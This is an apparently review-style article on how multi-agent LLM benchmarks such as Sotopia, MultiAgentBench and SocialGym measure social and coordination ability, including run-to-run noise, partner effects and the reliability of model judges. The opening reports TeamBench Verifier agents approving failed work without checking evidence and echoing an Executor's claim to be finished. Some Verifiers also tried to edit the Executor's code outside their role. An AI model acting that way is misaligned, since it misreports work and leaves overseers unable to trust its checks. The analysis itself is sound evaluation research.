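TeamBench's Verifiers approved 49.4% of the work that the grading program rejected (384 of 778 cases). This excludes 942 runs in which the Verifier gave no valid verdict. If all of those count as failing work that the Verifier rejected, the rate falls to 22.3% (384 of 1,720). Rejecting good work was much rarer, at 6.6%. Some Verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, while others repeated the Executor's claim to have finished. Removing the Verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points in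 the tests with Gemini-3 Flash, whereas adding a Planner raised it by only 2.4.

Kim and colleagues warn that MultiAgentBench's coordination score may have the same weakness, because it also relies on a language model's approval. The comparison is reasonable but indirect. A Verifier decides whether code meets its requirements without being able to run it, while MultiAgentBench's judge rates a conversation on a five-point scale, so the error rate for one can't be applied to the other.

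A success rate can't substitute for a coordination score. Kim and colleagues compared teams with enforced roles to teams whose roles existed only in the prompts, and the two passed about the same share of tasks (40.5% and 42.7%). But with prompts alone, Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times, compared with 72 when the roles were enforced. About 79% of the key terms for critical information in the requirements appeared in the Planner's messages, but only 24% appeared in the Executor's actions and their output. The 24% is a lower bound on how much information got through, since an Executor can follow an instruction without repeating its words.

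### Gains smaller than the noise

Even identical teams get different results from run to run. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop. In one version, agents started with notes about earlier failed attempts. In another, they got warnings when they were about to repeat a failed action, and in a third they got neither. On the first attempt at each task there were no earlier failures to report, so all three versions should have done equally well.

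They didn't. The version without help beat the one with warnings by 10 points in the first run and tied it in the second. The version with notes beat the one with warnings by 18 points in the first run, which was statistically significant even after correcting for several comparisons, but lost to it by 3 in the second. Over both runs, the 95% confidence interval for the cleanest comparison ran from −2 to 12 points, and the interval for the largest difference reached about 15.

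Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then listed ten gains that eight earlier papers had reported for coordination methods. Seven were below 12 points, one was between 12 and 15, and two were higher. They call the list illustrative, but it does show that a gain of a few points from a single run needs more support. It doesn't show that the seven gains are false, because the earlier papers used other models, tasks and measures, and the noise was close to zero when the same model did airline tasks instead.

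MultiAgentBench was not on the list, but its 3% improvement from cognitive planning needs this check. In TeamBench's tests of mixed teams, 28.9% of results flipped between runs even at a temperature of 0, and MultiAgentBench runs its agents at 0.7. For pass-or-fail tasks with a success rate near 50%, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that detecting a 5-point gain takes about 1,000 tasks, a 10-point gain about 250 and a 15-point gain about 110, even when both teams do the same tasks. Ratings on a scale can need fewer, but MultiAgentBench has at most 100 tasks per scenario and compared team sizes on only 20 papers.

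## Partners and opponents: whose ability a score reflects

Running more episodes makes a score more precise, but in a conversation or game the score also depends on the other participants. For example, a buyer pays more for the same chair when the seller is stubborn than when the seller is generous. The score therefore reflects both models, and only further comparisons can show how much each contributed.

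### Two models and four pairings

Suppose two models, A and B, haggle over prices, and a judge rates from 0 to 10 how well each one achieved its goal. The table uses invented numbers.

| Invented scores | With A as the other party | With B as the other party | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Model B | 5 | 7 | 6 |

A is the better negotiator, since it scores one point higher than B against either opponent. But in self-play, where one model plays every party, A gets 6 and B gets 7, so B looks better. This happens because A is also the tougher opponent, and whoever faces it scores two points lower than against B. Each score in the table is a sum of three parts:

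score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the other party

The overall average is 6.5. Playing as A adds 0.5 points and facing A subtracts 1, so A's self-play score is 6.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 6. B's is 6.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 7. Self-play combines a model's effect as a player with its effect as a partner, and running more episodes cannot separate them. When the two parties cooperate, a capable partner raises the other's score, so self-play would exaggerate A's lead instead of reversing it.

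Some pairings don't fit such a simple sum. If A scored only 4 against itself, it would score higher than B when the opponent is B (8 to 7) but lower when the opponent is A (4 to 5), so the ranking of the two models would depend on the opponent.

A model's results also depend on the other models taking part in larger groups. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated a social network in which different models ran the accounts. Posts by accounts running on gpt-oss-20b drew 48% more comments than chance would predict in networks with three models, and 93% more in networks with four. The four-model networks always used the same four models, so the higher figure may be due to which models took part rather than how many.

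### How the three benchmarks fill the other seats

In AgentBench's card game, every model plays against the same simple scripts. This makes the scores easy to compare, but they don't measure how well a model would play against an opponent that adapts.

Sotopia pairs each of its four models with all four, including itself, and averages each model's scores over those partners. All the models face the same partners, so the comparison between them is fair. But the averages depend on which partners are used, and half of the partners were the two weaker models, Llama-2-70b-chat and MPT-30b-chat.

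Zhou and colleagues found that a weak partner lowers a strong model's result. In one episode, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat play two characters trying to find out whether they have a friend in common. Llama keeps failing to answer when GPT-4 asks whether it knows any of GPT-4's friends. GPT-4 points this out and tries to steer the conversation back, but Llama still doesn't answer. Both fail, and GPT-4's low score mostly reflects its partner's behavior.

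A weak partner can also hide differences between other models. Llama-2-70b-chat scored below GPT-3.5 in general, but not when MPT was the partner. Zhou and colleagues think this is because MPT is so much weaker than the rest. Most of Sotopia's scenarios are fundamentally cooperative, which is why weak partners lower scores so much. In a sale, a weak opponent should raise the score, so an average over all scenarios mixes opposite effects.

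MultiAgentBench usually gives every seat on a team to the same model. In Werewolf, the tested model plays all the villagers and GPT-4o plays all the werewolves. Zhu and colleagues chose GPT-4o as a stable and challenging opponent. The tests start from 100 saved games in which GPT-4o played every seat. In the one-day test, the tested model may therefore take over villagers after GPT-4o has already spoken and voted for them, and perhaps used up the witch's potions. GPT-4o also rates the villagers' coordination.

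This setup compares villager models fairly, but only against one opponent. Llama-3.3-70B's villagers beat GPT-4o's werewolves more often than GPT-4o's own villagers did. Llama may be better at Werewolf in general, or it may have coped unusually well with GPT-4o's way of lying. Its villagers also only had to convince copies of themselves, which may be easier than winning the trust of villagers run by another model.

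Zhu and colleagues name no separate opponent for bargaining, so each model apparently played both the buyers and the sellers. If so, GPT-4o mini earned its top score as a seller by negotiating with GPT-4o mini buyers, and it is hard to tell whether the seller was persuasive or the buyers were easy to persuade.

### What a different partner does to Sotopia scores

Later papers that use Sotopia's tasks don't always average over partners as it does, which makes their scores hard to compare with Sotopia's 2023 scores. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) report a goal completion score of 8.31 on the full set of tasks and 7.17 on the hard ones. They had a language model rate how much each remark in conversations between GPT models contributed to the outcome, then trained an agent on these ratings while it talked to itself.

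The gap between the 8.31 reported in *SOTOPIA-RL* and GPT-4's 7.62 in 2023 could come entirely from a difference in partners. GPT-4's score is an average over four partners, two of them weak, and the abstract of *SOTOPIA-RL* doesn't name the partner behind its scores. A model that scored 8.3 with good partners and 6.9 with weak ones would average 7.6 over an equal mix.

On the hard tasks, the trained agent scored 7.17 and GPT-4 scored 4.85, but GPT-4 was talking to people, so part of the 2.32-point gap could come from the change of partner. The training probably helped, since Yu and colleagues report that their agent beat all the other methods they tested, but only comparisons with the same partner can show how much it helped.

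### SocialGym: a tournament of ten models

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) addresses the partner problem directly. It extends the software of Sotopia, which Zhou and Sap also worked on, from two agents to groups. Its 22 games include the Prisoner's Dilemma, bargaining, bluffing games such as Liar's Dice, and hidden-role games such as Werewolf. The rules of each game decide who wins, so no language model has to judge the result.

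Ten models played 4,588 episodes in a round-robin tournament, in which each model played every other model but never itself. Three were OpenAI models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), and seven were open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In the six hidden-role games, one model filled all the seats on a team, as in MultiAgentBench, but each model played both sides against every opponent.

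For the 18 competitive games, He and colleagues turn the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The average rating is 1000, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected chance of winning:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

GPT-5-mini has the highest overall rating, 1122, and Qwen3-1.7B the lowest, 922, so GPT-5-mini should win about 76% of their games. Because the formula accounts for the opponent's rating, beating a strong model raises a rating more than beating a weak one. The other four games are about cooperation and have no Elo ratings. For these, SocialGym reports how often a model scored higher than the other players, which doesn't show whether the group succeeded together.

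SocialGym also rates each side of the hidden-role games separately. In Resistance, five players send teams on missions that hidden Spies try to sabotage.

| Model | Rating on the Resistance side | Rating as a Spy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1296 | 1076 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 603 | 1050 |

GPT-5-mini was the best Resistance player of the ten models but ranked only near the middle as a Spy. It did well as Resistance because it kept Spies off its teams. Only 43% of the teams it proposed included a Spy, compared with 79% of teams picked at random. Qwen2.5-3B was almost as good a Spy as GPT-5-mini, although GPT-5-mini scored 693 points higher as Resistance. The two sides have equal chances of winning when everyone plays at random, so these gaps come from the models rather than the rules.

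Across the ten models and six hidden-role games, a model's ratings on the two sides differ by more than 100 points in 37 of 60 cases. Some of this difference comes from the games themselves. In Chameleon, where one player has to hide that they don't know a secret word, that player's side has a 200-point advantage even under random play. But a benchmark that tests only one side, as MultiAgentBench does with its villagers, can rank models quite differently from one that tests both.

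Qwen3-1.7B has the lowest overall rating but came first in Sheriff, Insider and the Minority Game. In Sheriff, players take turns inspecting the others' bags for smuggled goods, and the one with the most gold wins. GPT-5-mini often took a bribe instead of inspecting the bag. Taking the bribe earned it slightly more gold than an inspection would have, but left the smuggler about 5 gold further ahead. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe and 79% of the others. It hardly adapted to its opponents, but inspecting most bags happened to work against models that smuggled a lot.

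In Insider, a group asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, then tries to identify the hidden player who knew it from the start. Qwen3-1.7B's questions were so poor that the hidden player usually had to name the word, which gave them away. When the word was found, Qwen3-1.7B's group caught the hidden player 76% of the time, while GPT-5-mini's group, which asked better questions, did so 26% of the time. The Minority Game rewards players for choosing the less popular option, and no strategy can beat random choice by much, so finishing first is weak evidence of skill.

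In Werewolf, a model's results depend on its opponent. The results against other models come from 27 games per side, and the self-play results from 60 games.

| GPT-5-mini's win rate in Werewolf | Against the other nine models | Against itself |
|---|---|---|
| As the werewolves | 89% | 37% |
| As the villagers | 96% | 63% |

GPT-5-mini's werewolves won most of their games because the other models' villagers were worse at spotting them. Gemma3-12B's werewolves won 90% of their self-play games, but this could just as well be because its villagers are easy to fool as because its werewolves are skilled. The self-play results alone might therefore make GPT-5-mini look like a poor werewolf by comparison.

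The win rates depend strongly on the opponent, but the Elo ratings seem fairly stable. He and colleagues recalculated each model's rating using only its results against the top three models, the middle four or the bottom three, and the ratings changed by 8 points on average. But this check combines all 18 games, so a model that does unusually well against strong opponents in one game and unusually badly against them in another could still appear stable. It also can't show how the ratings would change if much stronger models joined, and the pool has no frontier model from 2026.

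### Choosing who fills the other seats

The best choice depends on what the score is for. The last column below gives the number of episodes needed to test ten models on Sotopia's 450 tasks, with each model playing both characters.

| Other party | What it can show | What it can't show | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model (self-play) | How well copies of a model work together | Whether a result comes from a strong player or a weak opponent | 4,500 |
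| One fixed model or script | Which models do better with that partner | Whether the order holds with other partners | 9,000 |
| Every model in turn (round-robin) | How a model does across a pool, and how it affects its partners | How it would do with partners outside the pool | 45,000 |
| People | How well a model deals with people | How it would do with other models | 9,000, each with a person |

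Self-play costs the least to run and is the right test for a developer who plans to use a team of identical agents. It can't rank models in a game that one side must win. If a model's werewolves win 37% of their games against its own villagers, those villagers win 63%, so the model averages 50% across the two roles, as every other model does.

A fixed partner makes it easy to add new models, since the old results remain comparable. But if the fixed partner is also one of the tested models, it is the only one that plays against itself, as GPT-4o does in MultiAgentBench's Werewolf. A fixed opponent works best for testing a change to one model. He et al. had GPT-5-mini write a strategy guide based on its own past games, then gave it to the model's werewolves and left the villagers unchanged. The werewolves' win rate rose from 37% to 67%. Since the opponents were the same in both tests, the guide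 very likely caused the increase, though it might not help against other models.

Scripts make good fixed opponents for checking that a model can play at all. SocialGym includes a player that moves at random, and all ten models rated 44 to 244 points above it overall. But across four of the simplest games, including Rock-Paper-Scissors, the typical model was only 10 points better than random, and two models were clearly worse than random.

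A round-robin gives the best evidence about a model's general ability, but the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models. Going from ten models to twenty would raise the number of episodes in the table from 45,000 to 180,000. Testing only some of the pairings and tasks can reduce this number. Ranking the models on a random sample of about 800 SocialGym episodes gave almost the same order as the full tournament (a correlation of 0.94). The whole tournament cost about $170 in fees for the OpenAI models, plus the computing for the open ones. When a score is a plain average over partners, as in Sotopia, adding a model also changes every other model's score, because each one gets a new partner. Publishing the score for each pairing would let readers look up the results for the partners that matter to them.

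None of these tests can replace human partners for measuring how a model deals with people. People are expensive and vary more than a model with fixed settings, so a study needs many conversations to find small differences. Zhou and colleagues could afford human partners for only 20 tasks, and SocialGym uses none.

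## Judged scores: how well model judges agree with people and with rules

Sotopia uses GPT-4 as its judge. MultiAgentBench uses an LLM judge to score coordination in all six scenarios and results in some of them, such as research and bargaining. Researchers can check a judge against human raters or against results that fixed rules decide. Both checks are easy to misread, because a judge can agree with people in one sense and disagree badly in another.

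### Agreement, correlation and bias

Agreement is how often two raters give the same score. Raters who guess will sometimes agree too, so researchers often report kappa, which removes the agreement expected from chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the raters always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's uses how often each rater gives each score, while Randolph's assumes that raters who guess would choose each score equally often.

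Correlation measures how closely two raters' scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Bias is the average difference between the judge's scores and people's. The invented scores below show why one of these measures isn't enough on its own.

| Conversation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's score | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Judge's score | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

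The judge ranks the conversations exactly as people do, and the correlation is 1. But the judge and the people never give the same score, and the judge's scores average 2 points higher, a bias of +2. A developer who requires an average of 7 before releasing a model would therefore release one that people rate at 5.

When the same judge scores two models, any bias cancels out only if it affects both scores equally. If the judge adds one point to a strong model's score and two to a weak one's, the gap between them looks one point smaller than it is.

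### Sotopia's check against human raters

Zhou and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They accepted 43 of 235 applicants, rejecting those whose ratings correlated poorly with the researchers' own. This probably made the human scores more consistent, but it also means the scores partly reflect how the researchers read the scales. The paper's main text gives 200 episodes with several raters each, while its appendix gives 222 episodes with two raters each, 180 of them between models and 42 involving at least one person.

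Zhou and colleagues merged each 11-point scale into five bands, then averaged Randolph's kappa over the seven dimensions to get the raters' agreement of 0.503. Raters guessing at random would pick the same band a fifth of the time, so a kappa of 0.503 means that two raters picked the same band about 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.503). The table shows how much kappa varies across the dimensions. The last two columns give the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human scores, depending on who played the character.

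| Dimension | Agreement among people (kappa) | GPT-4 and people, when models played | GPT-4 and people, when people played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secret | 0.95 | 0.22 | – |

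GPT-4's scores account for about half of the variation in people's goal scores (the square of the correlation, 0.71² = 0.50) but only 5% of the variation in their scores for secrets. Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can stand in for human raters on some dimensions when models play, but only on goal completion when people play. They write that the correlations fall on every other dimension when people play. However, the correlation for social rules rises from 0.33 to 0.42. People played in only 42 episodes, so neither the falls nor the rise is very certain.

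On secrets and social rules, people agree well with each other, but GPT-4's scores correlate poorly with theirs. Both can happen because hardly anyone leaks a secret. If 96 of 100 characters keep theirs, two raters who give nearly everyone a zero will agree almost all the time, but a few disagreements over the other four can make the correlation low. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), which tests judges on matching database records, explains its own results the same way. The judges' correlation with people was only 0.23 to 0.41 on the matching pairs, all of which people had scored high, and 0.78 to 0.87 on the rest.

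A low correlation doesn't prove that GPT-4 can't spot a leak, but other evidence suggests that it misses some. For secrets and social rules, its scores were often well above the range of the human raters' scores. On the hard tasks, GPT-4 found no leaks when people talked with people, while human raters gave those 40 performances an average of −0.50, the same as if two characters had given away a critical secret and the rest had leaked nothing. GPT-4 also found no broken social rules in GPT-4's own performances, where the human raters' average was −0.38.

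For goal completion, GPT-4's correlation with people looks surprisingly high next to a kappa of only 0.38 among the people themselves. Part of the reason is that Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the average of the raters, which is less noisy than any one of them. Suppose two people's scores correlate at r. A judge exactly as noisy as either of them would then correlate with their average at:

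r ÷ √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

If r is 0.5, this gives 0.58, so the judge seems to agree with people more than they agree with each other, even though it is no better a rater than either of them. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in LLM answers, found this pattern with three ratings per answer and gives averaging as the likely explanation.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to improve on their judge. Llama 2's correlation with human scores for goals was only 0.24, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4. Giving GPT-4 a description of each part of the scale left its correlation for goals unchanged but lowered it for believability from 0.45 to 0.35, and for social rules from 0.33 to −0.59. They call the result slightly worse, but −0.59 would mean that the judge tended to give higher scores for social rules where people gave lower ones.

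### A judge that is kinder to weaker models

More than 74% of GPT-4's scores were within one standard deviation of the human score, and when GPT-4 disagreed with people, it was more likely to score higher. The size of the difference varies by model, as the table shows for two dimensions.

| Model playing | Goal, rated by people | Goal, rated by GPT-4 | Difference | Believability, rated by people | Believability, rated by GPT-4 | Difference |
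|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.30 | 7.62 | +0.32 | 7.63 | 9.28 | +1.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.19 | 6.45 | +1.26 | 6.80 | 9.15 | +2.35 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 4.27 | 5.38 | +1.11 | 4.28 | 8.10 | +3.82 |

The judge and people rank the three models in the same order, but the gaps between the models differ. On goals, people put GPT-4 2.11 points ahead of GPT-3.5, and the judge put it 1.17 ahead. On believability, people scored Llama 3.35 points below GPT-4, while the judge scored it only 1.18 below. Believability accounts for 5% of GPT-4's overall lead over GPT-3.5 in the judge's scores and 19% in people's. The judge agreed much more closely with people on relationships, where its averages were within 0.1 of theirs for all three models.

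These averages cover different sets of episodes. GPT-4 rated all 7,200, while people rated a sample and did not score the weakest model, MPT. If the sample also left out conversations with MPT as the partner, people's scores would be somewhat inflated, and the judge's true bias would be larger than the table shows.

GPT-4's scores for its own model were the closest to people's, so there is no sign here that it favored itself. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) looked for favoritism towards a model family and found that its judge scored GPT outputs 0.33 above human raters and Claude outputs 0.15 above them, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). A more worrying bias appears in *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), which used LLM ratings to select conversations for training an agent and found that LLM judges overestimated agents trained specifically for social interaction.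 A constant correction can't fix this, because scores are most inflated for the models that researchers want to compare with the rest.

### MultiAgentBench's check in one game

Zhu and colleagues had six people familiar with language-processing research rate 60 Werewolf tasks, with two raters per task. The raters had the same instructions and inputs as the judge and scored communication and planning from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for each model, and the last two columns give coordination scores calculated from those averages.

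| Model | Communication, people | Communication, judge | Planning, people | Planning, judge | Coordination score, people | Coordination score, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.94 | 3.89 | 3.44 | 3.89 | 73.8 | 77.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.44 | 3.75 | 71.9 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.61 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 69.4 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.19 | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.00 | 63.8 | 61.2 |
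| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.62 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 3.00 | 56.8 | 60.0 |

Zhu and colleagues write that the largest gap between their judge's and people's communication scores is within 0.38, and conclude that the judge reliably captures what people see. But 0.38 is the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, and the gap for GPT-4o mini is 0.61. People rated GPT-4o mini almost a point above Llama-3.1-8B for communication, while the judge gave both exactly 3.00. GPT-4o mini's coordination score is close to those of the two leading models when based on people's ratings, but tied for last and more than 17 points behind them when based on the judge's.

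On average the judge has almost no bias here, but only because its errors in different directions cancel out, so a comparison between two particular models could still be biased. The judge also gave three of the five models an average planning score of exactly 3.00, which suggests that it picked the middle of the scale nearly every time.

Zhu and colleagues say that they calculated three kinds of correlation, with p-values, to show that the judge agrees with people, but their account of the human evaluation gives only the averages. The five pairs of averages give a Pearson correlation of 0.72 for communication and 0.81 for planning. Neither is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.88 when there are only five pairs. Correlations over the 60 individual tasks would be much more informative.

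Werewolf is also the scenario where people and a judge have the most conversation to base their scores on. Close agreement between them there would be weak evidence of how well the judge rates coordination in Minecraft.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports a fuller check of an automated judge. Four experts labeled 100 runs by teams of agents, half of them successes and half failures, without knowing the model, the score or the judge's label. The judge's agreement with the expert majority ranged from a kappa of 0.51 to 0.73 across four dimensions. This is decent evidence that software can recognize some coordination problems, although combining the experts' labels raises the agreement here too. On the dimension where the judge's kappa with the majority was 0.71, the experts' kappa with one another was only 0.40.

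### SocialGym's check against the rules of a game

Competitive games allow a check on model judges without human raters, because the rules decide who wins. For SocialGym's tournament, He and colleagues had the model Qwen3.8-27B score every player on Sotopia's seven dimensions. They then compared the scores of each pair of players in the same episode whose results differed, 15,501 pairs across the 18 competitive games. A pair counted as 1 if the judge gave the more successful player a higher overall score, 0.5 if the scores were tied, and 0 otherwise. The average was 92.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The judge's average scores for the ten models also correlated at 0.98 with the models' Elo ratings.

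The main problem with this test is that the judge could read the outcome in the transcript. A player's goal in these games is to win, so a high goal completion score may only reflect the win. He and colleagues therefore recalculated the results without that score. The judge's agreement with the outcomes fell to 81.0%, and the correlation with Elo fell to 0.95.

Even those figures are hard to interpret, because a judge whose transcript includes the result may score the winner higher on the other dimensions too. Cutting each transcript off before the result would be a better test. The correlations with Elo are also raised by averaging over about a thousand episodes per model and by including a wide range of models. Telling GPT-5-mini from a model with 1.7 billion parameters is much easier than telling two similar models apart.

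The test still gives some useful information about individual dimensions. Scores for social rules were zero almost everywhere, since lying in a bluffing game doesn't break a rule, so they didn't help rank the models. The secrets dimension did better than it had in Sotopia. In the six hidden-role games, the judge's scores for secret-keeping correlated at 0.67 with FANToM, a test of theory of mind, and at 0.77 with PrivacyLens, a test of handling private information. They correlated at about 0.1 with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

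He and colleagues also used rules to measure secret-keeping, counting how often players gave away the secret word or location in two of the games, and found a similar pattern. With ten models this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the judge did poorly on secrets in Sotopia partly because leaks were rare.

### Social Arena: choosing the better reply

Model judges seem to do much worse when comparing two replies to the same situation. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models continue a scene as the same character, such as a successful founder meeting a former colleague whose career has stalled. Each model wrote the character's thoughts and a single reply. Trained annotators decided whether one response was better, both were good or both were poor, and explained why.

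To test LLM judges, they had three experts settle the correct labels for 152 of these comparisons, then gave the same comparisons to four models and to individual human annotators. The last column shows how often the written explanation matched the experts'.

| Evaluator | Correct label | Matching explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.7% | 15.8% |
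| Kimi K2.5 | 44.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 42.8% | 25.0% |

Guessing evenly among the four labels would give 25%, so the judges did better than chance but were closer to chance than to a human annotator. With 152 comparisons, the standard error is about 4 points, so luck could easily explain the differences between the four judges but not the gap of roughly 40 points between them and people. The four judges are models from 2026, so the weaknesses of Sotopia's judge are not due only to its age.

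Some of the gap may come from bias rather than poor judgment. Two of the labels depend on an absolute standard, so a lenient judge that answers "both good" where the experts chose "both poor" gets no credit, even if it rates the replies as equally matched. The overall accuracy doesn't separate this mistake from preferring the wrong reply. The replies in each pair may also be harder to tell apart than those of Sotopia's models, which ranged from GPT-4 to a model that often failed to stick to its assigned character.

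When a judge scores goal completion in Sotopia, the conversation also shows whether the other character agreed to share the blanket. In Social Arena, the judge has to predict how well a remark would be received, with no record of the other person's reaction. This could explain why judges do well on goals and game results but badly on the quality of what someone says.

*Simple Agents, Biased Judges* (2026) also found that LLM judges do not reliably reflect people's preferences for naturalness, engagingness and overall quality in social conversations among several speakers. Believability, which depends partly on naturalness, was one of the dimensions that Sotopia's judge scored most generously.

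### Dividing the work between judges, rules and people

The main reason to use model judges is that human ratings are expensive. Sotopia's raters earned $12.40 an hour and needed 10 to 15 minutes per episode, so two ratings for each of the 7,200 original episodes would have cost around $30,000 to $45,000. A fifth model in the tournament would have added 4,050 episodes. Social Arena spent $132,400 on recruiting and training annotators and collected 17,676 votes, or about $7.50 per vote.

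Rules are easy to apply, but they don't cover everything worth measuring. He et al. acknowledge that settling a disagreement or building long-term trust has no clear winner. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, accept that model judges scale well and suit open-ended work, but warn that the judges' biases carry over into the results. They add that human voters have biases too, and may prefer a long or confident answer to an accurate one.

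Goal completion is the dimension best suited to a model judge. The judge's scores correlate with human scores most strongly on this dimension, whether models or people play, and they put the three models in the same order as human scores did. The judge's goal scores are less suitable for measuring how far apart models are. Relationship scores are usable as averages over many episodes but not for individual conversations, because human raters picked the same band as each other only about a third of the time.

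Rules should take over wherever the result is a number or a win. In the antique chair sale, where the buyer's target is $80 and the seller's is $90, a program could score the buyer at any final price p between them:

buyer's score = (90 − p) ÷ 10

The seller gets the rest, so a price of $85 gives each side 0.5. A language model would only have to find the final price in the transcript, which is easy to check. The same is true of much of the financial dimension, where the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's scores dropped from 0.62 to 0.34 when people played.

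Rules can also partly score secret-keeping, because the benchmark's designers know each secret in advance. A program can search for a secret word, as SocialGym does. It would miss a character who reveals a brother's crime in different words, so a judge could look for those cases, preferably in tasks that tempt characters to leak. People still need to score believability and social rules, at least on a sample of episodes. Knowledge needs a clearer definition first, since neither the judge nor the human raters were consistent about what counts as new and important.

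Kim and colleagues recommend tying a judge's coordination scores to program checks or to results that people have audited, and reporting how often the judge and the checks disagree. MultiAgentBench could do this in Minecraft and the database scenario, where rules already score the result. The judge would also need to be compared with human raters in each scenario, because a judge that rates Werewolf discussions well may not recognize good teamwork in coding.

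Human raters can also correct a judge without replacing it. If they rate a random sample of each model's episodes, researchers can estimate the judge's bias for each model and subtract it. With Sotopia's goal scores, subtracting 0.32 for GPT-4 and 1.26 for GPT-3.5 would restore the 2.11-point gap that human raters found. Researchers have to repeat this whenever they add a model or change the judge.

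## Social ability: what each benchmark covers and what it leaves out

Social ability is the set of skills an agent needs when the outcome depends on what other parties know, want and do. Even with a judge that makes no mistakes, a benchmark can only score the skills its tasks bring out. For example, selling a chair to a stranger tests how well an agent negotiates, but not whether it remembers what a returning buyer paid last time.

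A model can be good at one of these skills and poor at another. In SocialGym, GPT-5-mini was the best of ten models on the honest side in Resistance but only average as a spy. *AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split with private information. Qwen2.5-14b was good at working out what others knew, while Llama-3-8b was better at keeping its own secrets.

The table gives a simple test for each of twelve skills. "Scored" means the tasks call for the skill and at least one of the tested model's scores should rise or fall with it. "Present but not scored" means the skill can come up, but the model gets no credit for it.

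| Skill | Test | AgentBench | Sotopia | MultiAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | Does the agent get better terms than the other side first offered? | Absent | Scored | Scored |
| Persuading | Does the other party change its mind? | Absent | Scored | Present but not scored |
| Cooperating | Do parties with compatible goals all reach them? | Absent | Scored | Scored |
| Keeping secrets | Is the other party unable to name the secret afterwards? | Absent | Scored | Present but not scored |
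| Deceiving | Does the other party come to believe something false that the agent wanted it to believe? | Absent | Present but not scored | Present but not scored |
| Detecting deception | Does the agent pick out liars more often than chance? | Absent | Present but not scored | Scored |
| Inferring what others know | Can the agent answer questions about what another party knows or wants? | Present but not scored | Present but not scored | Present but not scored |
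| Following norms | Does the agent keep to a rule when breaking it would help? | Absent | Scored | Absent |
| Maintaining a relationship | Would the other party want to deal with the agent again? | Absent | Scored | Present but not scored |
| Acting in a group | Does a group of three or more do better because of the agent? | Absent | Absent | Scored |
| Remembering past dealings | Does the agent use what it learned in an earlier encounter? | Absent | Absent | Present but not scored |
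| Dealing with humans | Does the agent do as well with people as with models? | Absent | Scored | Absent |

Sotopia scores seven of the skills, MultiAgentBench four and AgentBench none. Negotiating and cooperating are the only skills that both Sotopia and MultiAgentBench score. None of the three benchmarks scores deceiving, inferring what others know or remembering past dealings.

### The contested cells

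**AgentBench.** In the lateral thinking puzzles, the agent has to find out what the host knows, which arguably involves inferring what others know. But the host only referees and answers honestly, so a good score shows only that the agent asks useful questions, a skill it could also use with a search engine.

**Sotopia** scores secret-keeping as its own dimension, but leaks were too rare for the scores to separate the models. GPT-4's average is equivalent to giving away a critical secret in about 50 of its 3,600 performances, and the weakest model's to about 25. Most conversations give the other character no reason to ask about the secret. The scale also treats every leak as a loss, although Zhou and colleagues point out that revealing a secret can build trust. Scores for social rules also separate the models poorly, because few tasks tempt a character to break a rule.

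Sotopia's knowledge dimension comes close to testing inference, but it rates what a character has learned, regardless of how. A character who is told the other's budget can score as well as one who infers it, and nobody checks whether what a character believes about the other is correct.

Sotopia's cell for acting in a group could change without new software, because its design allows more than two agents, although all 450 tasks have two. A third character would add new problems, such as forming an alliance or telling one listener something while keeping it from another. Dealing with humans counts as scored only because of the 20 tasks in Sotopia-hard, so a model tested only on the other 430 gets no score for it.

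**MultiAgentBench.** Werewolf is a game about deception, but the tested model plays only the villagers, so it is never scored as a deceiver. Zhu and colleagues exclude the werewolf role because it needs little teamwork. That justifies leaving it out of a coordination score, but it doesn't explain why a benchmark of competition should leave out how well a model lies.

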